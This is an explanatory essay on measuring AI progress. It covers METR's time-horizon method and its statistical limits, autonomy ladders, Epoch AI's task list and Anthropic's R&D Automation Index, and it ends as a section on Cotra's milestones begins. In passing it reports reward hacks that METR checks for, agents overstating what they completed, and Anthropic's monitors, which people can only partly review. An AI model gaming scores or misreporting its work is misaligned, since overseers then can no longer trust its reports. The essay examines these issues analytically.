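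METR starts by collecting self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can score the result of each one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that TH1.1 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needed one hour and another needed four, the geometric mean is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

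To test a model, METR first tries it on a small, separate set of tasks to find software that lets the model use tools well. It then runs the resulting agent six times on each task in the main set. Staff check whether the agent had enough resources to do the tasks, and look for reward hacks, which are ways of getting the score without doing the task. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time the task takes people. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

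### The curve and a worked example

Let $t$ be the human time for a task, $h$ the model's 50% horizon and $b$ the slope. METR's logistic curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\right)}$$

When $t = h$, the logarithms are equal and the chance of success is one half. Each doubling of $t$ multiplies the odds of failure by $e^b$. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope $b$ on the original tasks is roughly 0.6, so that factor is about 1.8.

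Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6. To find its horizon at any other success rate $q$, we solve the equation for $t$:

$$t_q = h \cdot 2^{-\frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

For 80%, $\ln(0.8/0.2)$ is 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31. The 80% horizon is therefore 2.31 halvings below 40 hours, or about 8 hours. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of 12 minutes.

The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope. With a slope of 0.25, a model with the same 40-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 51 minutes. When more than half of the models have slopes below 0.25 on a set of tasks, METR considers the link between human time and success too weak for a horizon to be meaningful.

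Researchers also choose the shape of the curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method, which fits a logistic curve, to a collection of mathematical programming problems. It also fitted a curve in which the chance of success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons, but they differ more at high success rates. Under exponential decay, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes, about three times the 99% horizon from the logistic curve. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

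### What a horizon does not mean

Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, explains in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that a horizon is the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A 40-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model works by itself for 40 hours. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write code in one go and have less to look up.

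It also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every 40-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. If repeated runs were independent and the type of curve METR uses gave the right probabilities, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. For many tasks, then, running the agent again after a failure won't help much.

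"80% success" is ambiguous because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates two meanings. It can mean that the model solves a task of average difficulty for its length 80% of the time, or that it has an 80% chance of solving a task picked at random from those of that length. The second is stricter, since the hardest tasks lower the average success rate more than the easiest ones raise it. The two agree at 50%. Moss thinks METR's 80% figure roughly matches the first meaning, while Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon in the second way. Someone deciding whether to hand over a varied set of tasks needs the second.

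Horizons also depend on the type of work. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar exponential rates but differed in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. For video understanding, how long a task takes people barely predicted whether models succeeded. Even within software, METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that a program can't score.

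The technology writer Ramez Naam tries to measure how much this matters in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam compares 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google have published for their internal work with METR-style horizons estimated for the same models from a general benchmark index. The benchmark-based figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

Some of that gap probably comes from impossible tasks, an objection Naam's post also raises. Suppose 19% of the tasks given to the model in the worked example can't be done, for example because a file is missing or the request is contradictory. The model's overall success rate then can't exceed 81%, however short the task is. Its 80% horizon drops from 8 hours to 15 minutes, but its 50% horizon only from 40 hours to 23. An 80% horizon on uncurated work may therefore reflect the work more than the model. But a company that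 hands out such work still has to deal with the failures, whatever their cause.

### From TH1.1 to TH2

TH1.1 soon had too few hard tasks. METR's February 2026 progress report says that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

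METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), came with a new set of tasks, TH2. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR estimates some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old set. The new set also has more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that call for judgment.

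*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the headline result that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about one working week. That length is presumably METR's usual 50% horizon. If GPT-6 Astra also had the average slope from the original tasks, its 80% horizon would be about one working day, as in the worked example.

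| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

Faisal also gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year, which is much faster than the long-run trend. METR put the doubling time at 196 days, or about 3.6-fold growth per year, in its January 2026 announcement of TH1.1. The original and updated tasks gave the same number of days, but METR hadn't retested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both calculations used the same old estimates for those models. Press accounts of the November update often say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. They are probably describing its most recent stretch, since four months doesn't match METR's own figure for the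 whole period.

The recent pace is at least consistent with the individual results. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Going from 12 to 40 hours by September takes 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months. This is only a rough check, because the two results come from different sets of tasks and the 12-hour figure was very uncertain.

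### Equal ratios, unequal steps

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as 30 minutes to 5 hours. The curve behind it also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks, using results from 26 AIs.

They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve $f$ that can bend but never go down, and that is the same for every AI:

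$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $\alpha$ is the AI's ability, and $\beta$ is a slope that all the AIs share. If $f$ is a straight line, this is METR's method with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller version in which each task has its own hidden difficulty, partly shared with the rest of its family, which explains why some 30-minute tasks are much harder than others. They tested both versions by predicting results for task families left out of the fitting, and both beat the straight line on all 12 measures.

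The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its range, but it is almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes. For an AI, tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. A small gain in ability can therefore move an AI from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. This most affects six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

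Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's ability without converting it into time. After they rescaled the abilities to fit METR's axis, the points were almost identical to METR's. A straight line fitted to all the tasks seems to have averaged out the flat stretch and measured ability quite well. METR's chart may therefore be a good picture of how AI has improved, even though its time axis is misleading between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

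*BRIDGE* (2026) finds a simpler pattern, in which difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and gets a doubling time of about six months. The two results differ less than they seem to, since a straight line is a fair summary of a curve with one flat stretch. But *BRIDGE* also uses the line to infer from a task's difficulty how long people would need for it, when nobody has timed them. If the flat stretch is real, this can't work well for tasks of middling difficulty, because a model's results would be much the same whether people needed 2 minutes or 30.

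Nobody has drawn the curve for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the limit of the TH1.1 data. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could be flat or steep there. If it were flat between one week and one month, horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability. If it were steep, horizons could stall while models kept improving. Either would matter for the TH2 results, which have only just reached a working week.

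### Why long tasks are hard to measure

Long tasks are expensive to time. If four people each spend 160 hours on a month-long task, METR has to pay for 640 hours of skilled work to get one data point, and more if some attempts fail. Twenty such tasks would take more than six years of full-time work. This is probably why METR relies most on estimates for the longest tasks.

There are also few long tasks. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) objected that a crucial part of the chart depended on just 14 samples. It also pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's official horizon was 59 minutes, although the model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. According to Cotra, who works at METR, the dataset had 19 software tasks of more than 8 hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came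 out. The model solved 14 of them at least sometimes and four reliably.

The main problem is saturation, which happens when a model succeeds on most of the available tasks. The 50% point is then near or beyond the longest tasks, and its position depends on how the curve continues past the data. Suppose we know only that a model succeeds on 80% of 8-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 88 hours if the slope is 0.4, 40 hours if it is 0.6, and 27 hours if it is 0.8. The success rate is also uncertain. With 19 tasks, a result of 80% could easily have been 75% or 85% by chance, which at a slope of 0.6 would give horizons of 28 and 59 hours.

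This explains why the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace. Cotra relies on the model's success with tasks that had seemed out of reach rather than taking the 12-hour estimate literally.

Choices in the analysis also start to matter at this point. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake with regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted slope from becoming too steep. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

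Errors in the human times bias the results. Some of the tasks with the longest recorded times are there only because someone overestimated them, and a model that solves a 10-hour task labelled as 20 hours gets too much credit. METR thinks correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. The 80% horizons should perhaps go up by about 20%, because random errors in task length make the curve of success rate against task length look flatter than it is.

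METR averages only people's successful attempts, which has the opposite effect, because those who gave up on a task would presumably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took the failures into account and found that horizons rose by 28 to 47%. It also found that horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's.

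The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. That makes sense, because doubling every human time would double every horizon and leave the growth from one model to the next unchanged. Only an error that changes with task length can distort the growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggested one such error but had no data to test it. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make the longest recorded times too short compared with the rest.

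METR also measures tasks by how long they take people who are new to the work. Its contractors know their field, but they have never seen the codebase or talked to the people who built it. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. Suppose the cancellation button takes a newcomer five hours, including three spent learning how billing works, while the company's own engineer could build it in one. METR would call this a five-hour task. A model with a five-hour horizon could complete it in about half its attempts, but each success would save the company only one hour of its engineer's work.

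On longer tasks, the recorded time includes a good deal of learning, because a contractor who spends a month on an unfamiliar codebase gets to know it. A month-long task may therefore test whether a system can build up knowledge as it works, which a one-hour task doesn't. If the task requires such knowledge, and isn't just a lot of separate work, the time ladder begins to overlap with the higher rungs of the scope ladder.

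### When a long task is many short ones

METR tries to exclude work that is easy to split among people. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals another problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts would understand.

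Cotra doubts that many tasks lasting months are like this. Dividing an hour of debugging between several people would be hopeless because each step depends on the one before. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has separate parts, but they keep affecting each other. A month-long project usually divides fairly well, and a team may benefit from writing down how the pieces fit together. People nearly always divide projects that take years of work. Cotra suggests that most big software projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

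If that were completely true, the time ladder would have a top rung at around 80 hours. Agents that could reliably do two-week tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some acting as managers and dividing up the work. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because teams benefit when everyone has a feel for the whole project, and splitting a six-month project cleanly enough that nobody needs that feel might itself take two months. Newman's account of Scalyr is a more detailed version of this objection. Still, Cotra thinks the approach might work for many software projects, since agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more thorough records than people do. Cotra says it isn't clear how far it will go. On extremely well-specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler, agents already seemed to have horizons of more than 100 hours in early 2026, when the best model's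 measured horizon was 12 hours.

A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time that a large team would need. The spelling errors in the example might take one person weeks but a large team only an hour or two, so fixing them would no longer count as a long task. A difficult mathematical proof would still count as long, because extra people can't speed it up much. This method would be expensive because METR would have to hire whole teams to time the tasks, and it already struggles to pay individuals for the longest ones.

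## Ladders defined by how much people still do

Some ladders measure how much of the work people still do when they use AI, rather than how long it takes people without AI. They range from people doing all the work to AI doing all of it. Several are for programmers, who can place themselves on one in about a minute, and in September 2026 Anthropic used a ladder of this kind to report on its own research. A weakness of these ladders is that people's share of the work depends on what they let a system do as well as on what it can do.

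### Three ladders for programmers

Dan Shapiro's levels, which Willison summarises in *The Five Levels* (2026), mostly compare the AI to human workers of growing seniority.

| Level | What the AI does | What the programmer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Spicy autocomplete | suggests code, or answers in a chat window | writes the program and pastes in what is useful |
| 1: Coding intern | writes routine or unimportant snippets | reviews all of it |
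| 2: Junior developer | works as a programming partner | reviews every line |
| 3: Developer | writes most of the code | reviews code full time |
| 4: Engineering team | does the work | works on specifications and plans, like a manager |
| 5: Dark software factory | turns specifications into software | never looks at the code |

The last name comes from a Japanese factory staffed by robots, which can keep the lights off because robots don't need to see.

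People can stop reading code and still have work to do. Willison talked to a tiny team at the top level, later revealed to be part of the company StrongDM. The team's agents spent much of their effort testing, simulating the other systems its software had to work with, and running demonstrations. The people designed this arrangement and looked for better ways to show that the software worked. Some of them had more than 20 years' experience with systems that have to be very reliable. They had stopped reviewing code, but they still used much of the judgment that the scope ladder puts on its top rung.

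In January 2026, at least one team was on Shapiro's top level, even though the best models were still far from reliable on tasks that take people a week. The level therefore doesn't describe what models can do, and a team can reach it while there is still progress in capabilities to forecast.

In the same month, the veteran programmer Steve Yegge published a list of eight stages in his essay *Welcome to Gas Town*. A developer at the first stage uses little or no AI. In later stages, the developer uses an agent that asks permission before it acts, then one with the permission prompts switched off, then several at once. At the eighth stage, the developer builds software to coordinate many agents. Bassim Eledath's eight levels, excerpted in Conffab's *The 8 Levels of Agentic Engineering* (2026), run from "Tab Complete", where the programmer presses a key to accept a suggestion, to "Agent Teams".

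Shapiro's ladder mainly tracks what the programmer reads, while Yegge's tracks which tools the programmer uses, how many agents run at once, and whether those agents need permission. A developer could go up two of Yegge's stages in an afternoon by changing a setting and opening more windows, while using the same model.

Eledath says explicitly that the levels are about practice. In the example, Anthropic's team shipped a product called Cowork in 10 days, while another team with the same models couldn't get past a broken prototype. Eledath attributes the difference to how well each team used the models. That seems too strong, since the teams presumably also differed in people, products and existing code. But any of these explanations would make a team's level poor evidence of how good its model is. A team with a very good model may stay at level 2 out of caution, or may recklessly run a dark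 factory that produces bad software.

### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) builds this separation into its definition of an agent's autonomy, which is how far its developers have designed it to operate without its user's involvement. The paper distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

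The paper's example uses the same model, tools and request at every level to show that the levels don't depend on capability. The request is to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

A user acting as an operator plans the work and does the searching, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report when asked. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide up the tasks. The agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data, and the user can take over any part at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent runs the project and asks the user questions, such as which areas of the literature to explore further. The user can ask for changes but may not be able to take over or edit the results directly. An approver mostly signs off on what the agent wants to do, and an observer watches the agent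 work.

Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale also has "consultant" and "collaborator" levels, but in the opposite order, because their names describe the AI instead of the user. Their consultant is an AI that answers when someone asks it, so it comes below a collaborator. On the scale of user roles, a consultant is a person who answers only when the agent asks, so that level comes above collaborator.

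Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they describe as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. An agent with many powerful tools that keeps asking for feedback has a lot of agency but little autonomy.

The definition is a poor measure of how much people still do because the "user" can be another AI. If one agent directs another and checks each step, the second agent has low autonomy because its user is closely involved, even though no person has done anything. This will happen more often as companies run more agents that give work to other agents.

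Autonomy and capability are related. Developers can make any agent run unsupervised, but if it fails half the time, somebody will have to correct its work. Feng and colleagues accept that capability may influence autonomy, but they want evaluators to measure the two separately. They also suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves, so that other developers know what to expect from it.

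### What an approval costs

Scored separately, the agent that builds the cancellation button has a 90% success rate and permission only to propose changes. We can work out roughly when the company should let it release them without approval. Let $p$ be the agent's success rate, $r$ the share of its faults that a reviewer would catch, $H$ the cost of a fault that gets through, and $c$ the cost of one review. Reviewing is worth it when

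$$(1-p)\,r\,H > c$$

Suppose a review costs \$50 and catches 80% of faults. When the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the company should review any change where a fault would cost more than \$625. If the agent improves to 99%, the threshold rises to \$6,250. A potential \$2,000 fault therefore justifies a review at 90% but not at 99%. If a fault would charge thousands of customers twice and cost \$100,000, the company should keep reviewing such changes until the agent succeeds about 99.94% of the time.

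On this kind of ladder, a steady gain in capability shows up as sudden jumps, at different times for different work. The last jobs to reach the top may be easy ones where mistakes are expensive. A regulator or customer may also require a company to keep a review that fails this test.

### Epoch AI's task list

The programmers' ladders give one level to a whole team. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead breaks AI research and development (R&D) into tasks and rates each one in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Denain, Kwon and Ho, 2026). The paper argues that people who want to know when AI will automate AI research tend to extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or time horizons. Without a list of the tasks in that research, they can't tell which ones a rising benchmark score covers.

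Economists have a list like this for the whole US economy, called O\*NET, which describes about 1,000 jobs and the tasks in each. But its tasks are too broad for this purpose. The first task listed for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could cover almost everything an AI engineer does.

Epoch AI's own list has more than 60 tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle. One category, "Run", covers training runs and the operation of finished systems. Its tasks fall into three groups: watching runs and catching problems, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping the service to users reliable.

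The researchers split a task if AI would plausibly automate two parts of it at very different times. They also tried to divide work more finely where it needs "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree so much about how soon AI will have taste.

They then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much they thought current AI automates it. Anthropic uses the same scale under the labels AL0 to AL5.

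| Level | What the AI contributes | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: not used | nothing | everything |
| AL1: marginal | occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | the work, much as before |
| AL2: assists | real speedups or improvements on parts of the task | drive the work and review everything |
| AL3: collaborates | large chunks, under close direction | make the decisions and join the pieces together |
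| AL4: leads | most of the task from start to finish, given a general request | supervise, correct the course and approve the result |
| AL5: autonomous | the whole task | little or nothing |

This ladder measures different things at different levels, as some scope ladders do. AL0 to AL2 mostly describe how useful the AI is, while the levels from AL3 up describe who makes the decisions, so the scale is ordinal at best.

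Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and invites corrections. It also points out that a list drawn from human research may not suit AI research. For example, AI systems might not need to write summary memos if they can share information in other ways. New tasks could appear, and future systems might make progress in ways very different from today's research. Nobody yet knows which tasks AI would have to take over before AI progress sped up dramatically, so even a complete set of ratings wouldn't show how close that speedup is.

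### A broken pipeline at three levels

Anthropic uses the example of a nightly data pipeline that has broken. A data pipeline is a chain of programs that collects data, cleans it and puts it where researchers need it. Under Epoch AI's definitions, the top three levels would look something like this.

At AL3, a researcher finds in the morning that the data is missing. The researcher asks an agent to search the logs, reads its findings, and decides that the format of one source has probably changed. The agent writes a fix for the affected step. The researcher chooses whether to patch or rewrite the step, fits the new code into the pipeline, and restarts it.

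At AL4, the researcher tells the agent that last night's run failed and asks it to get the pipeline working. The agent finds the cause, writes the fix, tests it and reruns the job. The researcher reviews the change, perhaps sends it back once, and approves it.

At AL5, the agent detects the failure at two in the morning and repairs it. The researcher later finds the data in place and may never learn that anything went wrong.

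The fix could be the same ten lines of code in all three cases. Going from AL3 to AL4 takes more capability, because the agent has to diagnose the problem instead of the researcher. Going from AL4 to AL5 may take only an alarm that starts the agent and permission to release the fix. The levels are also a poor guide to scope. An agent that repairs pipelines at AL5 is doing feature-level work, while an agent at AL2 may be helping to plan a year of research.

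### Turning ratings into one number

A list of 60 ratings is hard to follow over time, so people want a single figure, such as the share of work at AL4 or above. If task $i$ has level $a_i$ and weight $w_i$, that share is

$$I = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i \ge 4]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a_i \ge 4]$ is 1 if the task is at AL4 or above and 0 if it isn't. The essay that introduced Epoch AI's list suggests tracking the fraction of tasks that AI has automated, but it doesn't propose weights, and the weights matter a great deal. Imagine a small team with three kinds of work in a month.

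| Work | Tasks | Hours per task without AI | Total hours | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing pipelines and other upkeep | 60 | 1 | 60 | AL4 |
| Writing code for experiments | 30 | 4 | 120 | AL3 |
| Deciding which experiments to run | 10 | 12 | 120 | AL2 |

On a single day, AI leads 60% of this team's work if every task counts equally, 33% if each kind of work counts equally, and 20% if the work is weighted by hours.

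Hours seem the fairest weights, provided they are the hours people would need without AI. Suppose each repair now takes a person six minutes of supervision, and the other work takes as long as before. The 60 repairs then take six hours out of 246, so AI would lead only 2.4% of the work if current hours were the weights. An index built that way would fall as automation succeeded. Hours without AI avoid this problem but get harder to estimate every year, as fewer people do the work by hand.

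Whichever hours we count, they don't measure how important a task is. If the team picks the wrong experiments, the other 180 hours are wasted, and a weight of 120 hours doesn't reflect that.

### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index applies Epoch AI's levels to the company's own work. It is one of the measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2026, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down together. The company wants other developers to take the same measurements, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

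IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the procedure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, all from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out this work, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

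In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, compared with less than 1% in February. Park's summary for Korean developers, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), adds that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. Subtracting the Claude-led share leaves at least 64% at AL3, where people still make the decisions and join the pieces.

Headlines such as Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) are right to put "leads" in quotation marks, because it is the name of a level at which a person still supervises and approves. The worry that Wheatley reports is about AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Repairing a pipeline and setting a new research direction can both be AI-led, and the 26% figure doesn't distinguish between them.

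The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change in a typical task, because an index like this counts only the tasks that have crossed a threshold. Suppose tasks are spread along a bell curve by degree of automation. If 1% of them were above the AL4 threshold in February and 26% in August, the whole curve moved up by about 1.7 standard deviations. In August, 90% of the work had reached AL3 and 26% had reached AL4, which makes the AL3 band about 1.9 standard deviations wide. On these assumptions, the average task rose by about one rung or slightly less in six months, which is still fast.

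AI could lead a quarter of the tasks while leading a much smaller share of projects from start to finish. If a project had five tasks picked at random from Anthropic's work, AI would lead all five in about one project in 840. Tasks in real projects aren't picked at random, and AI may lead some projects throughout, such as a long series of routine tests. But in most projects, a person would still make some of the decisions.

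Evidence from outside the company also suggests that leading tasks is a long way from doing research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave agents thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. This early result compares agents against only one technique, but it is consistent with finding nothing at AL5.

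The index measures who does the work but gives little information about how fast the work goes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines pace and, according to AP (2026), found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### Claude as the rater

Having Claude rate Claude's share of the work is an obvious weakness. Some automation was probably unavoidable with 15,000 tasks, and a separate judge model stops the investigator from grading its own findings. But two versions of Claude are likely to share blind spots. Agents may overstate what they have done (the subtitle of Owen and Bye's article on whether AI can automate AI research is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise"). If both versions tend to believe an agent's report that it "completed" a task, the judge won't catch the investigator's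 mistake.

The records may also overstate how independently agents work, because they include everything an agent does but only what a researcher types. A researcher might think about a problem on the way to work and then type one sentence. If that sentence was the key decision, the task belongs at AL3, but in the log it may look like a general request followed by hours of independent work by the agent.

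Errors near the line between AL3 and AL4 matter most because so much of the work is at AL3. If the judge mistakenly rates one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and makes no other errors, a reported figure of 26% means the true figure is about 19%.

The February figure limits how large such a bias can be. If the same judge had been making the same mistake in February, the reported share would have reached 1% even if only 10% of the work had been at AL3. The share at AL3, where Claude does large chunks of the work, was presumably far higher than that. Provided Anthropic rated both months the same way, a constant bias can't explain much of the rise. A growing bias could explain more, because the judge has less evidence of what people did as agents write more of the records.

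Park writes that, to trust the index, outsiders would need a common method across companies and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organizations monitor these figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Such a check needn't be large. If outside raters reviewed 400 randomly chosen tasks and rated 26% of them AL4, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. The raters would also need to interview the people involved, because rereading the same logs could repeat the judge's mistakes.

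### A changing mix of work

Even with a perfect rater, the index can move while every task stays at the same level. In the imaginary team, upkeep is already at AL4. The AI doesn't improve, but because repairs now take so little effort, the team starts asking for ones it would once have put off, and upkeep tasks rise from 60 to 200 a month. The AI-led share rises from 60% to 83% if every task counts equally, and from 20% to 45% if tasks are weighted by the hours they would take without AI.

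The mix could also shift the other way. When AI takes over a task completely, people may stop thinking of it as a task, and it may drop out of the records. Meanwhile, they take on new work, such as deciding which of forty agents to look at first, which starts at a low level. An index that adds new tasks and loses old ones could stay at 26% for years while AI took over more of what people used to do.

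Statisticians have the same problem with price indexes, since people change what they buy, and one remedy is to price a fixed basket of goods. Anthropic could rate the July 2026 tasks again each year with the same weights, and publish the result next to a figure for the current mix. The gap between the two would show how much of the change came from the mix. But the fixed list would gradually go out of date. It would also skew comparisons with February, because it leaves out work that people had abandoned by July and includes work that may have existed only because agents made it easy.

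Anthropic's figures on computing power show that the mix matters in practice. Park reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety research used 6% of the computing power for all AI R&D, but 12% of the computing power for AI-led R&D. The AI-led share was therefore twice as high in safety research as in AI R&D overall. If Anthropic moved computing power from other research into safety and nothing else changed, the overall AI-led share of computing power would rise. IT之家 notes the company's warning that safety research generally needs less computing power than training frontier models, so these percentages don't show how much effort goes into it.

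Anthropic expects all its figures to shift if developers agree to slow down. The same caution applies to any change in the company's plans. Even with the same Claude model, the figures could be quite different for a month spent preparing a big training run and a month spent studying finished models.

### How much supervision is left

Some measures of people's remaining work don't need a rater. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of R&D spending goes to capital rather than labour. If researchers stop writing code and spend their days reading agents' results, a time survey will show it directly. The capital share is easier to find in a company's accounts but harder to interpret, because it also rises when the company buys more computers for larger training runs. Neither measure shows whether the work people still do is essential.

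That is the main uncertainty about the top of Anthropic's index as well. AL4 requires a person to supervise and approve, but sets no standard for how carefully. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most-used internal platform alone. Automatic monitors checked all their actions and blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 20,000. Other monitors flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer. These company-wide safety checks are separate from whatever attention researchers give to their own agents, but their scale shows that people could read only a small part of the activity.

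A researcher who studies every change and one who approves everything without looking would probably leave similar records, and a judge would put both at AL4. But the second researcher contributes nothing, so that work is effectively at AL5. "None at AL5" therefore shows that Anthropic keeps people in the process. To find out whether the work needs them, the company would have to try it without them.

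## Milestones defined by removing the people or the AI

To find out whether AI work still needs people, a company could take the people away and see how much output falls. No company is likely to try this with its whole research staff, but several forecasters and AI companies define milestones by what would happen if one did. The basic quantity is a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{output without people}}{\text{output with people}}$$

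Suppose the staff of an AI lab leave, and its AI systems carry on with the same computers.

| $R$ | Progress in a year without people | Time to make a normal year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | never |
| 10% | about five weeks' worth | 10 years |
| 75% | nine months' worth | 16 months |
| 100% | a full year's worth | one year |

At 10%, the AI would be doing something no machine has done before, but the lab would soon be too far behind its competitors to catch up. At 75%, the lab would lose three months of progress a year. At 100%, the people would make no difference to the total. They might still do some jobs better than the AI, if the drawbacks of working with them cancelled out the benefit.

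We can also remove the AI, keep the people, and call the remaining share of output $S$. $R$ and $S$ don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) uses farming as an example. If all the people stopped working, tractors and harvesters would sit idle, so $R$ is zero. If farmers had to give up the machines, harvests would probably fall by well over 90%, so $S$ is well below 10%.

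### Cotra's six milestones

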